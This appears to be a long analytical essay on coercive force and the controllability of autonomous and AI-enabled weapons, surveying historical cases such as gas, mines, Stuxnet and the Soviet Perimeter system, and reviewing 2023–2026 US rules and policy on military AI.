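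Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain takes nearly the opposite view in *Cheap Threats* (2016). She argues that drones, contractors and precision bombing let the United States use force with so little sacrifice that its threats no longer show how determined it is. A government that barely cares about an issue can make the same threat as one that cares a great deal. In her data, American compellent threats succeeded 55 percent of the time during the Cold War and only 25 percent afterwards.

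The political scientist Todd Sechser doubts both Chamberlain's numbers and her reasoning. In *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, he points out that her comparison covers just 19 cases, and he disputes three of her Cold War successes. One is a supposed nuclear threat against China in 1953, which may never have reached the Chinese. Reclassifying the three cuts the Cold War success rate to 27 percent, almost the same as the later rate. He also asks why an opponent would doubt that a state will use force if the state would sacrifice almost nothing by using it.

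Sechser agrees with Chamberlain that methods of force requiring little sacrifice can hurt credibility, but for a different reason. A government that goes out of its way to avoid casualties may show that it isn't willing to suffer any. In 2011 President Obama announced that he would not send ground troops to Libya, so Muammar Gaddafi could see how far the Americans would go. Sechser concludes that American force still requires too much sacrifice, because the long ground operations that might defeat a stubborn opponent remain so demanding.

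Sechser's account fits fairly well with Sterbenz and Trager's. An opponent should believe a threat to use autonomous weapons to the extent that those weapons can carry it out. If drones alone can sink a small navy, a threat to sink it with drones is credible. But if the demand is that a government leave office, and only an army could enforce that, sending drones instead of soldiers may suggest that no army is coming.

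### Autonomy settings as a signal

The research institute RAND tried out some of these ideas in a wargame set in a future East Asia. The Americans, Japanese and South Koreans were trying to offset the influence of China, by then the region's strongest power, and every side had AI and autonomous systems. RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) reports that players set their systems to different levels of autonomy to signal resolve and commitment. A player who lets the machines act with less supervision is roughly like the mountaineer who steps closer to the edge.

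The speed of the autonomous systems then led to inadvertent escalation. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), an interview with the report's lead author, Yuna Wong recalls that the machines escalated in ways the players had not expected and could not manage. Before the game, her team had speculated that robots might destroy only each other and that nobody would care much. Instead, people died in the simulated conflict, and Wong says the game changed after the first deaths.

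The players wanted to adjust the level of danger by changing the settings, but this gave them much less control over it than they expected. RAND also judges that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding deterrence signals, particularly signals that one side wants to calm things down. If so, raising the risk may be easier than lowering it again.

One exploratory game can't show how often this would happen, and a similar game without autonomous systems might have escalated too. The game's lessons about signalling are also mixed. Crewed systems seemed to be better deterrents than uncrewed ones, which fits Sechser's point about avoiding casualties, but replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones did not necessarily look like a weaker commitment.

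### What a brinkman still needs to control

The political scientist Robert Powell argued that if both sides have secure nuclear forces and their leaders stay rational and in charge, limited attacks will stay limited. A state that wanted to practise brinkmanship under those conditions would have to create a risk of escalation itself, for example by handing control to an automated weapon.

Pauly and McDermott argue in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* that people already make crises uncertain. Leaders get angry, misread each other and want revenge, so a rival can never be sure that they will stop in time. During the Cuban missile crisis, an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and Soviet forces shot down another over Cuba without Moscow's permission. Kennedy and Khrushchev still chose how to respond to each event. If fear that a leader will choose badly is enough to coerce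 a rival, a government can keep all its weapons under firm control and still frighten its rivals.

The historian Marc Trachtenberg is sceptical of the idea that leaders lose control of events. *RJISSF Policy Roundtable II 5* summarises his view that talk of impersonal forces spiralling out of control conveniently lets politicians avoid responsibility for their decisions. If rivals share his scepticism, a threat based on losing control will persuade them only if they can see how that would happen.

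Suppose a navy creates a visible risk by sending autonomous patrol boats into disputed waters with orders to fire on any armed vessel that comes within a kilometre. The navy no longer decides whether a particular clash happens, but it still needs to control how likely clashes are, because a radius of five kilometres might start a war on the first day. It also has to be able to recall the boats if the rival agrees to leave. Otherwise $q$ stays close to $p$ and the rival gains little by leaving. Pauly and McDermott note that Schelling thought governments could change this kind of risk rapidly during a crisis.

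Reliability matters because the brinkman bears the risk too. If the earlier rival, which values the stake at 20, switches on an automated weapon with a 0.1 percent chance each day of starting a war by mistake, the accumulated risk reaches 2 percent after about 20 days. That is the most risk the rival would accept for the prize. With a tenth of that error rate, the weapon could stay on for about 200 days. But if engineers estimate the daily risk at 0.1 percent and the true rate is five times that, the government will reach its limit after about four days without knowing it. A brinkman should therefore be willing to pay for testing, much as a government planning a measured strike would.

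Being able to recall the boats weakens the threat, since the rival may wait for the navy to back down. The navy's government could deal with this by making early recall politically damaging, for example by promising in public that the boats will stay until the rival leaves. This would commit the government less firmly than a machine without an off switch would, but the boats would still obey a stop order, so the government could halt them if the sensors went wrong.

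Giving up the ability to recall a machine makes more sense for deterrence than for compellence. As *Credible Commitments* explains, a government can set up a tripwire and leave the next move to the opponent, with no deadline. The opponent complies by doing nothing, so the machine would have to recognise only the forbidden act. Giving up recall is probably most tempting for a nuclear state that expects a first strike would kill its leaders before they could order retaliation, since the ability to recall is worth little to leaders who may not be alive to use it.

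A state that made its launch automatic would still depend on its sensors. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an incoming American nuclear strike. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought it was a computer error and decided not to report it to his superiors. If the same warning had gone straight to an automatic launch system, his judgment would have made no difference.

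## Have armed forces turned down weapons they could not control?

If armed forces value control as much as the theory of coercion implies, some of them should have given up useful weapons because they couldn't control them. This is hard to check, because uncontrollable weapons usually have other faults. Biological and chemical weapons depend on the weather, but they also invite retaliation in kind and disgust most people. An army that renounces them may care about control, or it may never have wanted them. The best evidence would be an effective weapon that the enemy couldn't answer in kind and nobody found repulsive, but that its owners still rejected because they couldn't control it.

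### Germs and gas

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its research to defence. He said such weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics.

That reason fitted the American arsenal badly. The army had mostly chosen agents such as anthrax and tularaemia, which rarely or never spread between people, and trials in the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that such agents could work over very large areas. They were still poor battlefield weapons, since victims fall ill only days later and sunlight kills many germs. *A Farewell to Germs* (2002), Jonathan Tucker's history of the decision, describes other motives. Nuclear weapons already deterred a biological attack, and officials didn't want to show poorer countries a cheap way to kill huge numbers of people.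 Nixon also wanted an arms-control success while protesters were attacking the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep an offensive programme, so it was mainly civilians who turned the weapons down.

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its own programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. Its staff worked on smallpox and plague, which spread from person to person. According to Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the programme, planners reserved the contagious agents for distant targets in an all-out war. This is roughly what the coercion argument predicts for such a war.

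Armies learned early that gas could get out of control. At Loos in September 1915, the British released chlorine from cylinders, and in places the wind blew it back into their own trenches. After that they looked for better ways to deliver it, chiefly artillery shells, and both sides kept using gas until the war ended. Gas was therefore more controllable in 1939 than in 1915, yet the main powers in Europe didn't use it on the battlefield in the Second World War.

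Fear of retaliation explains more of this restraint than the difficulty of controlling gas does. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Japan used gas in China, when neither Ethiopia nor China could retaliate with gas. Germany had nerve agents that the Allies lacked, but an adviser told Hitler in 1943 that the Allies probably had them too. In July 1944 Churchill asked his staff to study drenching German cities with gas. They advised against it because Germany would retaliate and the attack probably wouldn't be decisive. In *Cooperation Under Fire* (1995), the political scientist Jeffrey Legro puts more weight on military habit, arguing that gas didn't fit the way these armies planned to fight. Soldiers did dislike depending on the wind, but Italy used gas in Ethiopia even though the wind was no more reliable there.

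### Mines, submarines and cluster munitions

A contact mine explodes when any ship touches it, and nobody can stop it remotely. Mines are also effective, and in May 1904, during the Russo-Japanese War, they sank two Japanese battleships in one day. Some broke loose and drifted, and China told the Hague peace conference of 1907 that mines left over from the war had killed at least 500 of its citizens. The governments there still didn't ban mines, but they agreed that an unanchored mine must become harmless within an hour of leaving its owner's control, and an anchored one as soon as it breaks free. Navies went on to lay enormous numbers of mines, including about 70,000 across the northern North Sea in 1918.

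Governments could even use mines for coercion. In May 1972 American aircraft mined the approaches to Haiphong, North Vietnam's main port. The Navy set the first mines to stay inactive for three days so that foreign ships could leave, and it fitted mines with timers that would eventually shut them off. The peace agreement of January 1973 required the United States to clear the remaining mines. In April the Navy stopped sweeping for about two months because Washington thought North Vietnam was breaking the agreement. No one could call back a mine once it was laid, but the American government could still decide when the pressure started and, within limits, when it ended.

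Submarines raise a different problem, because the captain can choose every target. The old rules required a submarine to warn a merchant ship and let its crew reach safety, which meant giving up surprise and risking gunfire. Germany restricted its submarines after one sank the liner *Lusitania* in 1915, killing 128 Americans, and did so again in May 1916 when the United States threatened to break off relations. This is good evidence of demand for control, since Germany gave up military effectiveness to keep a powerful neutral country out of the war.

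Germany lifted its restrictions on submarine attacks in February 1917, when its leaders thought they could win outright. The chief of the naval staff, Henning von Holtzendorff, had calculated that sinking 600,000 tons of shipping a month would make Britain sue for peace within five months, before American troops could make a difference. Britain held out by organising its ships into convoys, and the United States declared war in April. In December 1941, the United States also ordered unrestricted submarine warfare, within hours of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor.

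Cluster munitions scatter small bombs over a wide area, some of which explode only when somebody disturbs them years later. More than 100 states have joined a 2008 treaty banning them, after a campaign mainly about harm to civilians. The treaty exempts a weapon with fewer than ten submunitions if each is fairly heavy, can detect and engage a single target, and can destroy or deactivate itself. Manufacturers in Germany, France and Sweden make artillery shells of this kind, whose two submunitions search the ground for a vehicle as they fall. Those three governments gave up cluster munitions because of the lasting, indiscriminate harm they cause, but they were not much concerned about autonomy and kept a weapon that finds its own target.

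The United States, Russia and China stayed out of the treaty banning cluster munitions. In 2008 the Pentagon promised that after 2018 it would stop using cluster munitions that left more than 1 percent of their bomblets unexploded. It withdrew the deadline in 2017 because it didn't have enough replacements. In July 2023, when Ukraine was running short of ordinary shells, the United States sent it cluster shells with a stated failure rate of up to 2.35 percent. Ukraine promised not to use them in cities and to record where it fired them. Lithuania left the treaty in March 2025, citing the threat from Russia.

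### Code that spreads

Cyber operations are a closer parallel to AI, because malicious code can act for months on computers that the attacker can't see. Stuxnet, which the United States and Israel reportedly built to wreck Iranian uranium centrifuges, had several built-in limits. It damaged machinery only if it found the arrangement of motor drives used at the Natanz enrichment plant. An infected USB stick passed it to at most three computers, and the code stopped spreading after 24 June 2012.

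The limits on Stuxnet's spread worked badly, and the security company Symantec counted about 100,000 infected machines by September 2010. The limit on damage held, as far as anyone knows, since no other plant has reported wrecked equipment. That limit required detailed knowledge of how Natanz worked. The developers may have wanted it mostly for secrecy, because code that broke factories around the world would have attracted attention quickly, and the Iranians could then have looked for it.

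NotPetya had no comparable limit. In June 2017 Russian military intelligence hid it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It then spread by itself, making the data on infected computers unusable. Within hours it had crippled companies far from Ukraine, including the Danish shipping line Maersk, and it also reached the Russian state oil company Rosneft. The White House put the damage at about $10 billion. It is unclear whether Russia expected the code to spread so far, but it is very unlikely to have wanted to hit Rosneft.

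In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), the political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer explains why such operations often disappoint. Hackers exploit flaws in other people's systems and usually have to stay hidden until they strike. Hurrying means they learn less about the system and are more likely to make mistakes, while aiming for greater damage raises the risk of discovery or unintended effects. Improving speed, intensity or control therefore tends to make the other two worse. Maschmeyer tests this on Russian operations against Ukraine. In December 2015, hackers who had spent months inside the networks of Ukrainian power companies cut off electricity to about 230,000 customers, but engineers restored it within about six hours. NotPetya did far more damage, but the hackers had far less control over its effects.

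Russia faced only mild consequences for that loss of control. The American and British governments publicly blamed it in February 2018, and the United States added sanctions. An agency that expects such a response has little reason to spend another year building limits into a weapon.

### Always and never

Governments have worked harder to control nuclear weapons than any other weapon, but they have also planned to give up some of that control in an emergency. Leaders want nuclear weapons always to work when they give the order and never to work otherwise, which the political scientist Peter Feaver calls the always/never dilemma. A lock that stops a rogue officer will also stop a loyal one who has lost contact with the capital and doesn't have the code.

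In 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks, known as permissive action links, for American nuclear weapons in Europe. Some of those weapons hung under allied aircraft, guarded by little more than an American sentry. The order fits the limited-war argument fairly well, because his administration was also adopting flexible response, a strategy that a single unauthorised nuclear strike could have ruined.

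The armed forces were less keen on the locks. American missile submarines had no equivalent devices until the 1990s. Blair (1993) reported in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* that the American and Russian militaries both held all the codes needed for an all-out attack, although many people believed that only the presidents could supply them. Blair, a former missile launch officer, later claimed that the Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, had for years set the codes on its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros. The Air Force denied this.

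The "always" side of the dilemma has led governments to delegate authority in advance. From the 1950s, some American commanders could order nuclear retaliation themselves if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Bruce Blair found that these arrangements lasted until at least the mid-1980s, and presumed in 1993 that they were still in force. British prime ministers leave a handwritten letter in each missile submarine, telling the captain what to do if an attack has destroyed the government.

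Another answer is to launch before the enemy's missiles land. In 1979 William Odom, an army officer on the White House staff, objected to adding this option to the American war plan. He wrote in a memorandum, published by the National Security Archive (2019), that the warning systems were "just not good enough" and that the missiles would hit "empty Soviet silos". Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, find that states with plans to launch on warning or under attack have kept them and seem, if anything, more attached to them than before.

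### How Perimeter worked

The Soviet Union went further with Perimeter, which it built so that its missiles would fire even if a surprise attack killed its leaders. Blair pieced together how it worked from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it. In a crisis, the General Staff would send a message to a radio bunker about 40 miles south of Moscow. The message contained part of the codes that unlock the missiles and allowed the bunker to act alone. Equipment there would then check for a break in communications with the General Staff and for nuclear explosions nearby.

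If the equipment detected both, it would generate a launch order and send it through a buried antenna to special rockets as far as 600 miles away. These rockets would launch themselves and broadcast the order while flying over the missile fields for about half an hour. The nuclear missiles would receive it directly and fire without any action by their crews. American intelligence saw a rehearsal on 13 November 1984, when it tracked two Soviet missiles launched 40 minutes apart. The first was one of the broadcasting rockets, and its signal launched the second.

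In Blair's version, people do very little after the General Staff switches the system on, except for a small team that carries out "certain mechanical procedures". In other accounts, people make the final decision to launch. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, summarising a 2009 article in *Wired*, describes one man in a hidden bunker with a launch button. Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* describes three duty officers and sensors for light, tremors and air pressure. Horowitz writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) that in most accounts the system first tried to reach the General Staff and, if nobody answered, transferred launch authority to local commanders. Experts also disagree about whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed the system.

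Two Russian insiders told *Wired* that Perimeter was meant to restrain their own leaders, according to extracts in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*. A leader who sees a warning of incoming missiles may feel that he has to fire at once or lose the chance. If he knows that retaliation will happen even if he is killed, he can wait to find out whether the warning is false. The insiders had an obvious reason to make the system sound sensible, but their explanation does account for the secrecy, because a machine meant to calm its own side's leaders, unlike the device in *Dr. Strangelove*, can work without the enemy knowing about it. On this view, the Soviet Union gave up control over what happened after its leaders died so that they could keep more control while they were alive.

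### What seven governments have promised

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of the use of nuclear weapons. Israel, which doesn't officially admit to having nuclear weapons, and North Korea have not. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, collects their statements.

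| State | What it has said | Explicitly covers the information behind a decision? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Will keep a person "in the loop" for informing and executing the president's decisions (2026) | Yes |
| Britain | "Human political control" at all times (2022), and the joint pledge with France and the United States | Yes, in the joint pledge |
| France | Joint pledge of human control over all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions (2022) | Yes |
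| China | With the United States, "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (2024) | No |
| Russia | Human involvement and judgment "play a decisive role" (2026) | No |
| India | Decisions "will remain under human control" (2026) | No |
| Pakistan | Supports the principle, and endorsed a 2024 summit text close to the joint pledge | Yes, in the summit text |

Russia's statement is new. It had made no such commitment when Schwartz and Horowitz chose it for their survey experiments on automated nuclear threats.

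None of these states has defined human control in detail. Suppose that warning software reports 200 incoming missiles with 98 percent confidence and lists three responses, and the president has six minutes to choose one. The president makes the decision, but the software has shaped nearly everything he knows about it. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, has this kind of case in mind when he calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient. Even Perimeter might satisfy the looser pledges if, as some accounts say, an officer in the bunker makes the final choice.

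Some of the commitment may also be temporary. Su and colleagues quote the commander of Russia's nuclear missile force, who said in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical" because the technology had not yet been fully studied. Better technology could remove that objection. Some governments without nuclear weapons dislike the principle because they worry that a promise of human control makes a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate.

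The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (December 2025) demanded human control and oversight over nuclear command systems and urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies explaining how they would ensure it. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Britain, France, Russia, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and RSIS, a research school in Singapore, points out that every other nuclear-armed state abstained. In their *Explanation of vote* (2025), France, Britain and the United States complained that the text gave too little weight to AI's potential benefits, and they repeated their own pledge.

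A review conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in May 2026 produced nothing firmer. InDepthNews reports that negotiators removed wording on AI in nuclear command, which only Russia had opposed in earlier drafts. The conference then ended without an agreed document, mainly because of a dispute over Iran (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*).

The pledges show what these governments say they want, but the governments have given up very little to keep them so far. None of the statements mentions a system that the government has cancelled or slowed to keep its promise. The votes are weak evidence of the opposite, since governments often reject a UN text for reasons that have little to do with its main point.

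### Who would be tempted to automate

Horowitz argues that a state's willingness to automate its nuclear forces depends on how confident it is that it could retaliate after a first strike. A confident state gains little from faster or more automatic systems and still bears the risk that they will fail. A state that expects to lose most of its weapons or leaders in the first hour may accept that risk.

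Made-up numbers show how much difference this can make. Suppose a rival in a crisis has a 5 percent chance of attacking if it is sure to escape retaliation, and that this chance falls in proportion to the chance of retaliation. A state with a 90 percent chance of retaliating then faces a 0.5 percent risk of attack, and one with a 30 percent chance faces a 3.5 percent risk. An automatic system that raised the chance of retaliation to 95 percent would cut the risk of attack to 0.25 percent for both. If the system also added a 1 percent risk of a mistaken launch, and such a launch was as disastrous as an attack, the first state's total risk would rise from 0.5 to 1.25 percent, while the second's would fall from 3.5 to 1.25 percent.

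Horowitz names North Korea and perhaps Pakistan as states that might be tempted. He also thinks Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons, such as the Poseidon torpedo, could follow from its conventional weakness relative to the United States. The United States planned for crews on its new B-21 bomber, and the general responsible for it said in 2016 that he liked "the man in the loop", particularly for nuclear missions. North Korea's 2022 nuclear law supports the argument. It calls for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers the country's command system, though "automatic" may well mean standing orders to officers.

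The Soviet Union fits Horowitz's first argument only if confidence in survival covers the leaders as well as the weapons. It had thousands of warheads when it built Perimeter, many on submarines and mobile launchers, but it doubted that anybody would be alive to give the order. The United States had a similar worry and gave officers the authority to give it instead. Horowitz's second argument may help explain the difference. Autocratic leaders often distrust their own soldiers, and a machine won't refuse an order or join a coup.

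Horowitz presents this as a prediction, since states have barely begun to put modern AI into nuclear systems. He also expects most militaries to be cautious, because they want their weapons to work and their leaders want to keep control over escalation. But if drones and AI make it easier to track mobile launchers and submarines, states that now feel secure may start to want faster systems. Horowitz doubts that tracking alone would be enough for a successful strike, because the attacker would have to find and hit many moving targets at almost the same time.

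### When states accepted less control

Comparing a government's decisions at different times removes some of the effects of national culture and law. Germany restricted its submarines in 1916 and lifted the restrictions in 1917. In 2008, the United States set a deadline to stop using its least reliable cluster munitions, but fifteen years later it sent shells that failed its own standard to Ukraine, which was short of ammunition. The weapons hadn't become more controllable in between, but the governments expected to gain more from using them, or to lose more by holding them back.

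Restraint lasted longer when somebody powerful could punish the harm, as with gas in Europe and submarines before 1917. The victims of gas in Ethiopia could do little in return. Restraint was also easier when a state had another weapon that could do the job. Nixon could give up biological weapons because he had nuclear ones, and a government with missile submarines safely at sea has much less use for a system like Perimeter. In 1964 the United States cancelled Project Pluto, a nuclear-powered cruise missile that would have spread radiation along its route, possibly over allied countries. The United States already had ballistic missiles that were faster and harder to stop.

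None of these cases shows armed forces rejecting an effective and otherwise acceptable weapon purely because they couldn't control it. Such cases may be hard to find partly because engineers drop the worst ideas before anyone else hears of them. Another reason is that militaries can usually build in a limit, which sacrifices less than giving up the weapon. Timers on mines and Stuxnet's checks for the right machinery are early versions of operating limits.

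Militaries much less often kept the ability to recall a weapon after launching it. Nuclear bombers were the main exception. From the late 1950s the Strategic Air Command could send its bombers towards the Soviet Union on warning of an attack, and they would turn back at a set point unless they received a further order. Bombers took hours to reach their targets, so there was time to find out whether the warning was real. A ballistic missile takes about half an hour. Engineers could fit missiles with a device to destroy them by radio after a mistaken launch, but such proposals have never persuaded the American military, partly because an enemy who learned the code could destroy the missiles in a real attack.

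## What control do American rules require of military AI, and are the rules applied?

Governments have more often built limits into a weapon than kept the ability to recall it, and American rules on autonomous weapons also tend to favor built-in limits. The main rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It replaced a 2012 version, and a department official called the revision "a clarification, not a major change". Both versions require designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

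Neither version defines that phrase, which Human Rights Watch (2023) considers a missed opportunity. American diplomats have defended the vagueness at the United Nations, arguing that the right level of judgment differs between weapons and situations. This is a reasonable argument, since a gun that shoots down incoming rockets leaves its operator much less time to think than a drone looking for a parked truck, but the flexibility also makes the rule hard to break.

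A commander can exercise careful judgment before launching a weapon and have no control over it afterwards. An article on autonomy in War on the Rocks accepts this. It argues that describing a human as "in the loop" falsely implies continuous oversight, which even existing conventional weapons lack, and that the important human role is authorising force before launch. That authorisation may be enough to hold somebody responsible for a wrongful attack. But a coercer also needs control after launch, because the opponent may give in while the weapon is on its way.

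### Testing, limits and senior approval

The directive is more specific about testing. Before fielding a weapon, the department needs "sufficient confidence" that it will work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon also has to complete its attack within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must break off or ask the operator for more input.

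These operating limits come closer to calibrated force than anything else in the directive, because they limit the weapon to what a particular commander wanted at a particular time.

Most autonomous weapons also need senior approval twice. Before formal development, the department's heads of policy and research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. Before fielding, the same officials must agree again, except that the head of acquisition replaces the head of research. If engineers later change the algorithms, targets or intended setting so much that the weapon no longer matches what these officials approved, it needs both approvals again.

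Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected
- supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target objects and not people
- supervised weapons that protect deployed uncrewed vehicles in the same way
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against objects, such as jamming

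The defensive exemptions make sense, because a crew facing 30 incoming missiles can't approve each shot, and shooting down a missile is less likely to widen a war than bombing a city. The exemptions still carry some risk. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery in Kuwait mistook a British jet for an enemy missile and shot it down, killing both crew members.

The directive also does not apply to mines, cyber operations or software that isn't part of a weapon. It therefore doesn't cover a program that ranks targets for officers to approve, even if they accept nearly every suggestion. American forces relied on such software in the Iran war. As Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic points out, the directive does not bind the CIA, which has played an active part in armed drone operations abroad.

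### The fight over definitions

On 5 June 2026 President Trump gave the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, 90 days to update the directive and told him to review it every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, but it is unclear whether the department has issued a new version. Until it does, the 2023 text applies. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) warned its clients in June that the update could radically change the American approach.

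Some of the debate has been about definitions. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) favours updating the existing terms over replacing them, but accepts that there is no agreed definition of "autonomous weapons".

The definitions determine which weapons need senior approval. DefenseScoop (2023) reported that a weapon counts as semi-autonomous if its makers intend it to engage only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. If an operator marks twelve trucks on a screen, the drone that attacks them is clearly semi-autonomous. If she tells it to attack any military truck in a car park, it's less clear whether she has selected a group or only described one. If she tells it to attack any in the province, she has surely left the selection to the machine.

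A looser definition of "specific target groups" would let many more weapons skip the review, even if the directive's requirement for human judgment kept the same wording. The definitions and exemptions are therefore the first place to check whether the update weakens control.

### What "governable" covers

In February 2020 the Defense Department adopted five ethical principles for AI, which apply to decision-support software as well as weapons. They require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. A governable system can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people can "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior".

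The directive incorporates these principles, and together the two texts touch on all five properties of a controllable system.

| Property | Directive 3000.09 | 2020 principles |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable effects | Realistic tests against an adapting enemy | "Reliable": testing across the system's whole life |
| Operating limits | Attack stays within the intended time and area, or the weapon stops or asks | "Reliable": explicit, well-defined uses |
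| Stop or recall | Clear procedures for switching functions on and off | "Governable": people can shut down a misbehaving system |
| Account of what it did | Technology and data that staff can audit and explain | "Traceable": auditable methods and documentation |
| Security against takeover | Cybersecurity and protection against tampering | "Reliable": tests of security |

American rules match the needs of calibrated force least well on recall. The governable principle covers systems that misbehave, but a coercer may need to recall a system that is working perfectly, because the opponent has just given in.

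The directive's wording is broader, since its procedures for deactivating a weapon apply even when the weapon has no fault. But they concern the design of the operator's controls, and the directive doesn't require every weapon to keep a link to its operator after launch. Such a requirement would be expensive and would rule out weapons that have to work when communications are jammed.

The traceable principle has a similar gap. Under it, staff should understand how engineers built a system and where its data came from. That knowledge would help an investigator, but a government trying to prove that a strike was an accident also needs a record of what the drone detected and why it fired.

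As written, American rules deal best with weapons that malfunction or exceed their instructions, which should reduce accidental escalation. They do less to help a government that wants to change its instructions partway through an operation.

### What officers want

Rules also depend on the people who apply them, and there is little evidence about what those people think. *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) provides the best evidence, from an October 2023 survey of officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, which train many future generals and admirals. Each officer read about a military AI system and rated their trust in it and support for it from one to five. One group read a basic description, and the other four read versions in which the system made either battlefield or strategic decisions, under either human or machine oversight.

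Trust fell most when AI made strategic decisions under machine oversight, dropping 18.8 percent compared with the basic description. It fell 10.5 percent when humans oversaw such decisions. Support for AI making strategic decisions under machine oversight fell 18.3 percent.

For battlefield decisions, by contrast, officers most supported AI that acted under machine oversight, and they supported it significantly more than they trusted it. Lushenko suggests they may feel obliged to accept such systems because they expect the faster side to win. Officers who worried about falling behind other countries also tended to trust AI more.

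Lushenko concludes that officers consistently prefer human control, but his results seem to support this only for strategy. They still support the calibrated-force argument fairly well, because it mainly requires people to control political choices, such as when to attack, pause and stop. But battlefield decisions can have political effects too. For example, a machine might decide by itself to pursue a retreating patrol across a border, which is one of the most important choices in a limited war.

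In a second study, still under way in 2023, Lushenko found that officers' trust depended on factors such as precision, human oversight, protection of civilians and troops, and regulation, particularly international regulation. These concerns are mostly legal and practical. None is specifically about bargaining with an opponent, which fits Biddle's observation that American soldiers dislike thinking of force as a way to bargain.

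Lushenko's sample doesn't represent the American military as a whole, and the survey is three years old, which is a long time in AI. But the gap between trust and support still matters, because an officer who endorses a weapon may not expect it to behave reliably. Military support for AI is therefore weak evidence that the military has found a way to control it.

### Speed becomes the policy

The department's stated priorities changed sharply on 9 January 2026, when Hegseth sent senior leaders an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. He wanted an "AI-first" force and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

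In AI research, alignment means how well a system's behaviour matches what people want from it. If Hegseth meant the word that way, he was accepting less controllable AI in return for speed. But he may have meant agreement between offices, since the memo doesn't define the word and he made the same point in a speech that month while complaining about slow committees. His specific orders are better evidence than this one sentence.

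Hegseth started seven projects and wanted the first demonstrations within six months. One, Agent Network, develops AI agents to help with tasks from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike. Another, Open Arsenal, aims to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". Project Grant, the most relevant to coercion, is meant to change deterrence from "static postures and speculation to dynamic pressure with interpretable results". The memo gives no details, but this sounds like an attempt to adjust pressure on an opponent and measure the response, which is roughly what Washington tried to do by bombing North Vietnam.

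The other orders are mostly about speed. The department must be able to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. Contracts for AI services must allow "any lawful use", so that suppliers can't add their own restrictions. Hegseth listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the things that can block progress, and created a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. He told staff to weigh risks "as if we were at war".

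The 30-day rule is hard to combine with thorough testing. Hegseth wrote that the department can't rely on models that are "months or years old", so a model that spent four months in testing would be too old when it passed. This matters little for software that drafts emails, but Directive 3000.09 requires new tests when a weapon changes, and a new senior review if the change is large enough. The department could hardly follow both policies for a weapon that received a new model every month.

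In principle the board might waive the senior review, because the review is required by department policy and not by statute. Under the 2026 defence act, Congress would have to be told of any waiver.

In *The Pentagon's AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*, Janet Abou-Elias and William Hartung of the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint, complain that the strategy defines success as the speed of adoption and ignores reliability and performance. This is a little unfair, since Hegseth also ordered measures of how much each system helps its mission. Still, the memo sets deadlines for deployment but none for showing that a system stays within its limits.

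### The president asks for both

Trump's June order, *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (White House, 2026), also tells agencies to adopt AI faster and remove "unnecessary barriers". It replaced a Biden-era memorandum and, as the Council on Foreign Relations notes, revoked some restrictions from that period.

But Trump also ordered agencies to ensure their AI is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". He defined controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its results and "take corrective action as needed". This definition is broader than the governable principle, because a government might need to correct something even when the machine has made no mistake. Recalling drones after an opponent gives in would seem to count as corrective action.

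The order also requires agencies to give priority to research on controllability and to draw up standard testing methods within 120 days. It calls for a separate plan for computing facilities, which should include a range for testing national-security AI. This work would cost money, although the research and the range depend on funding from Congress.

Trump's order is firmest about outside interference. Agencies must ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or substantially change it without the government's approval. Officials must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, with limited exceptions. The order shows that the government is willing to risk losing a leading supplier to control who can switch a system off.

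### What happened inside the projects

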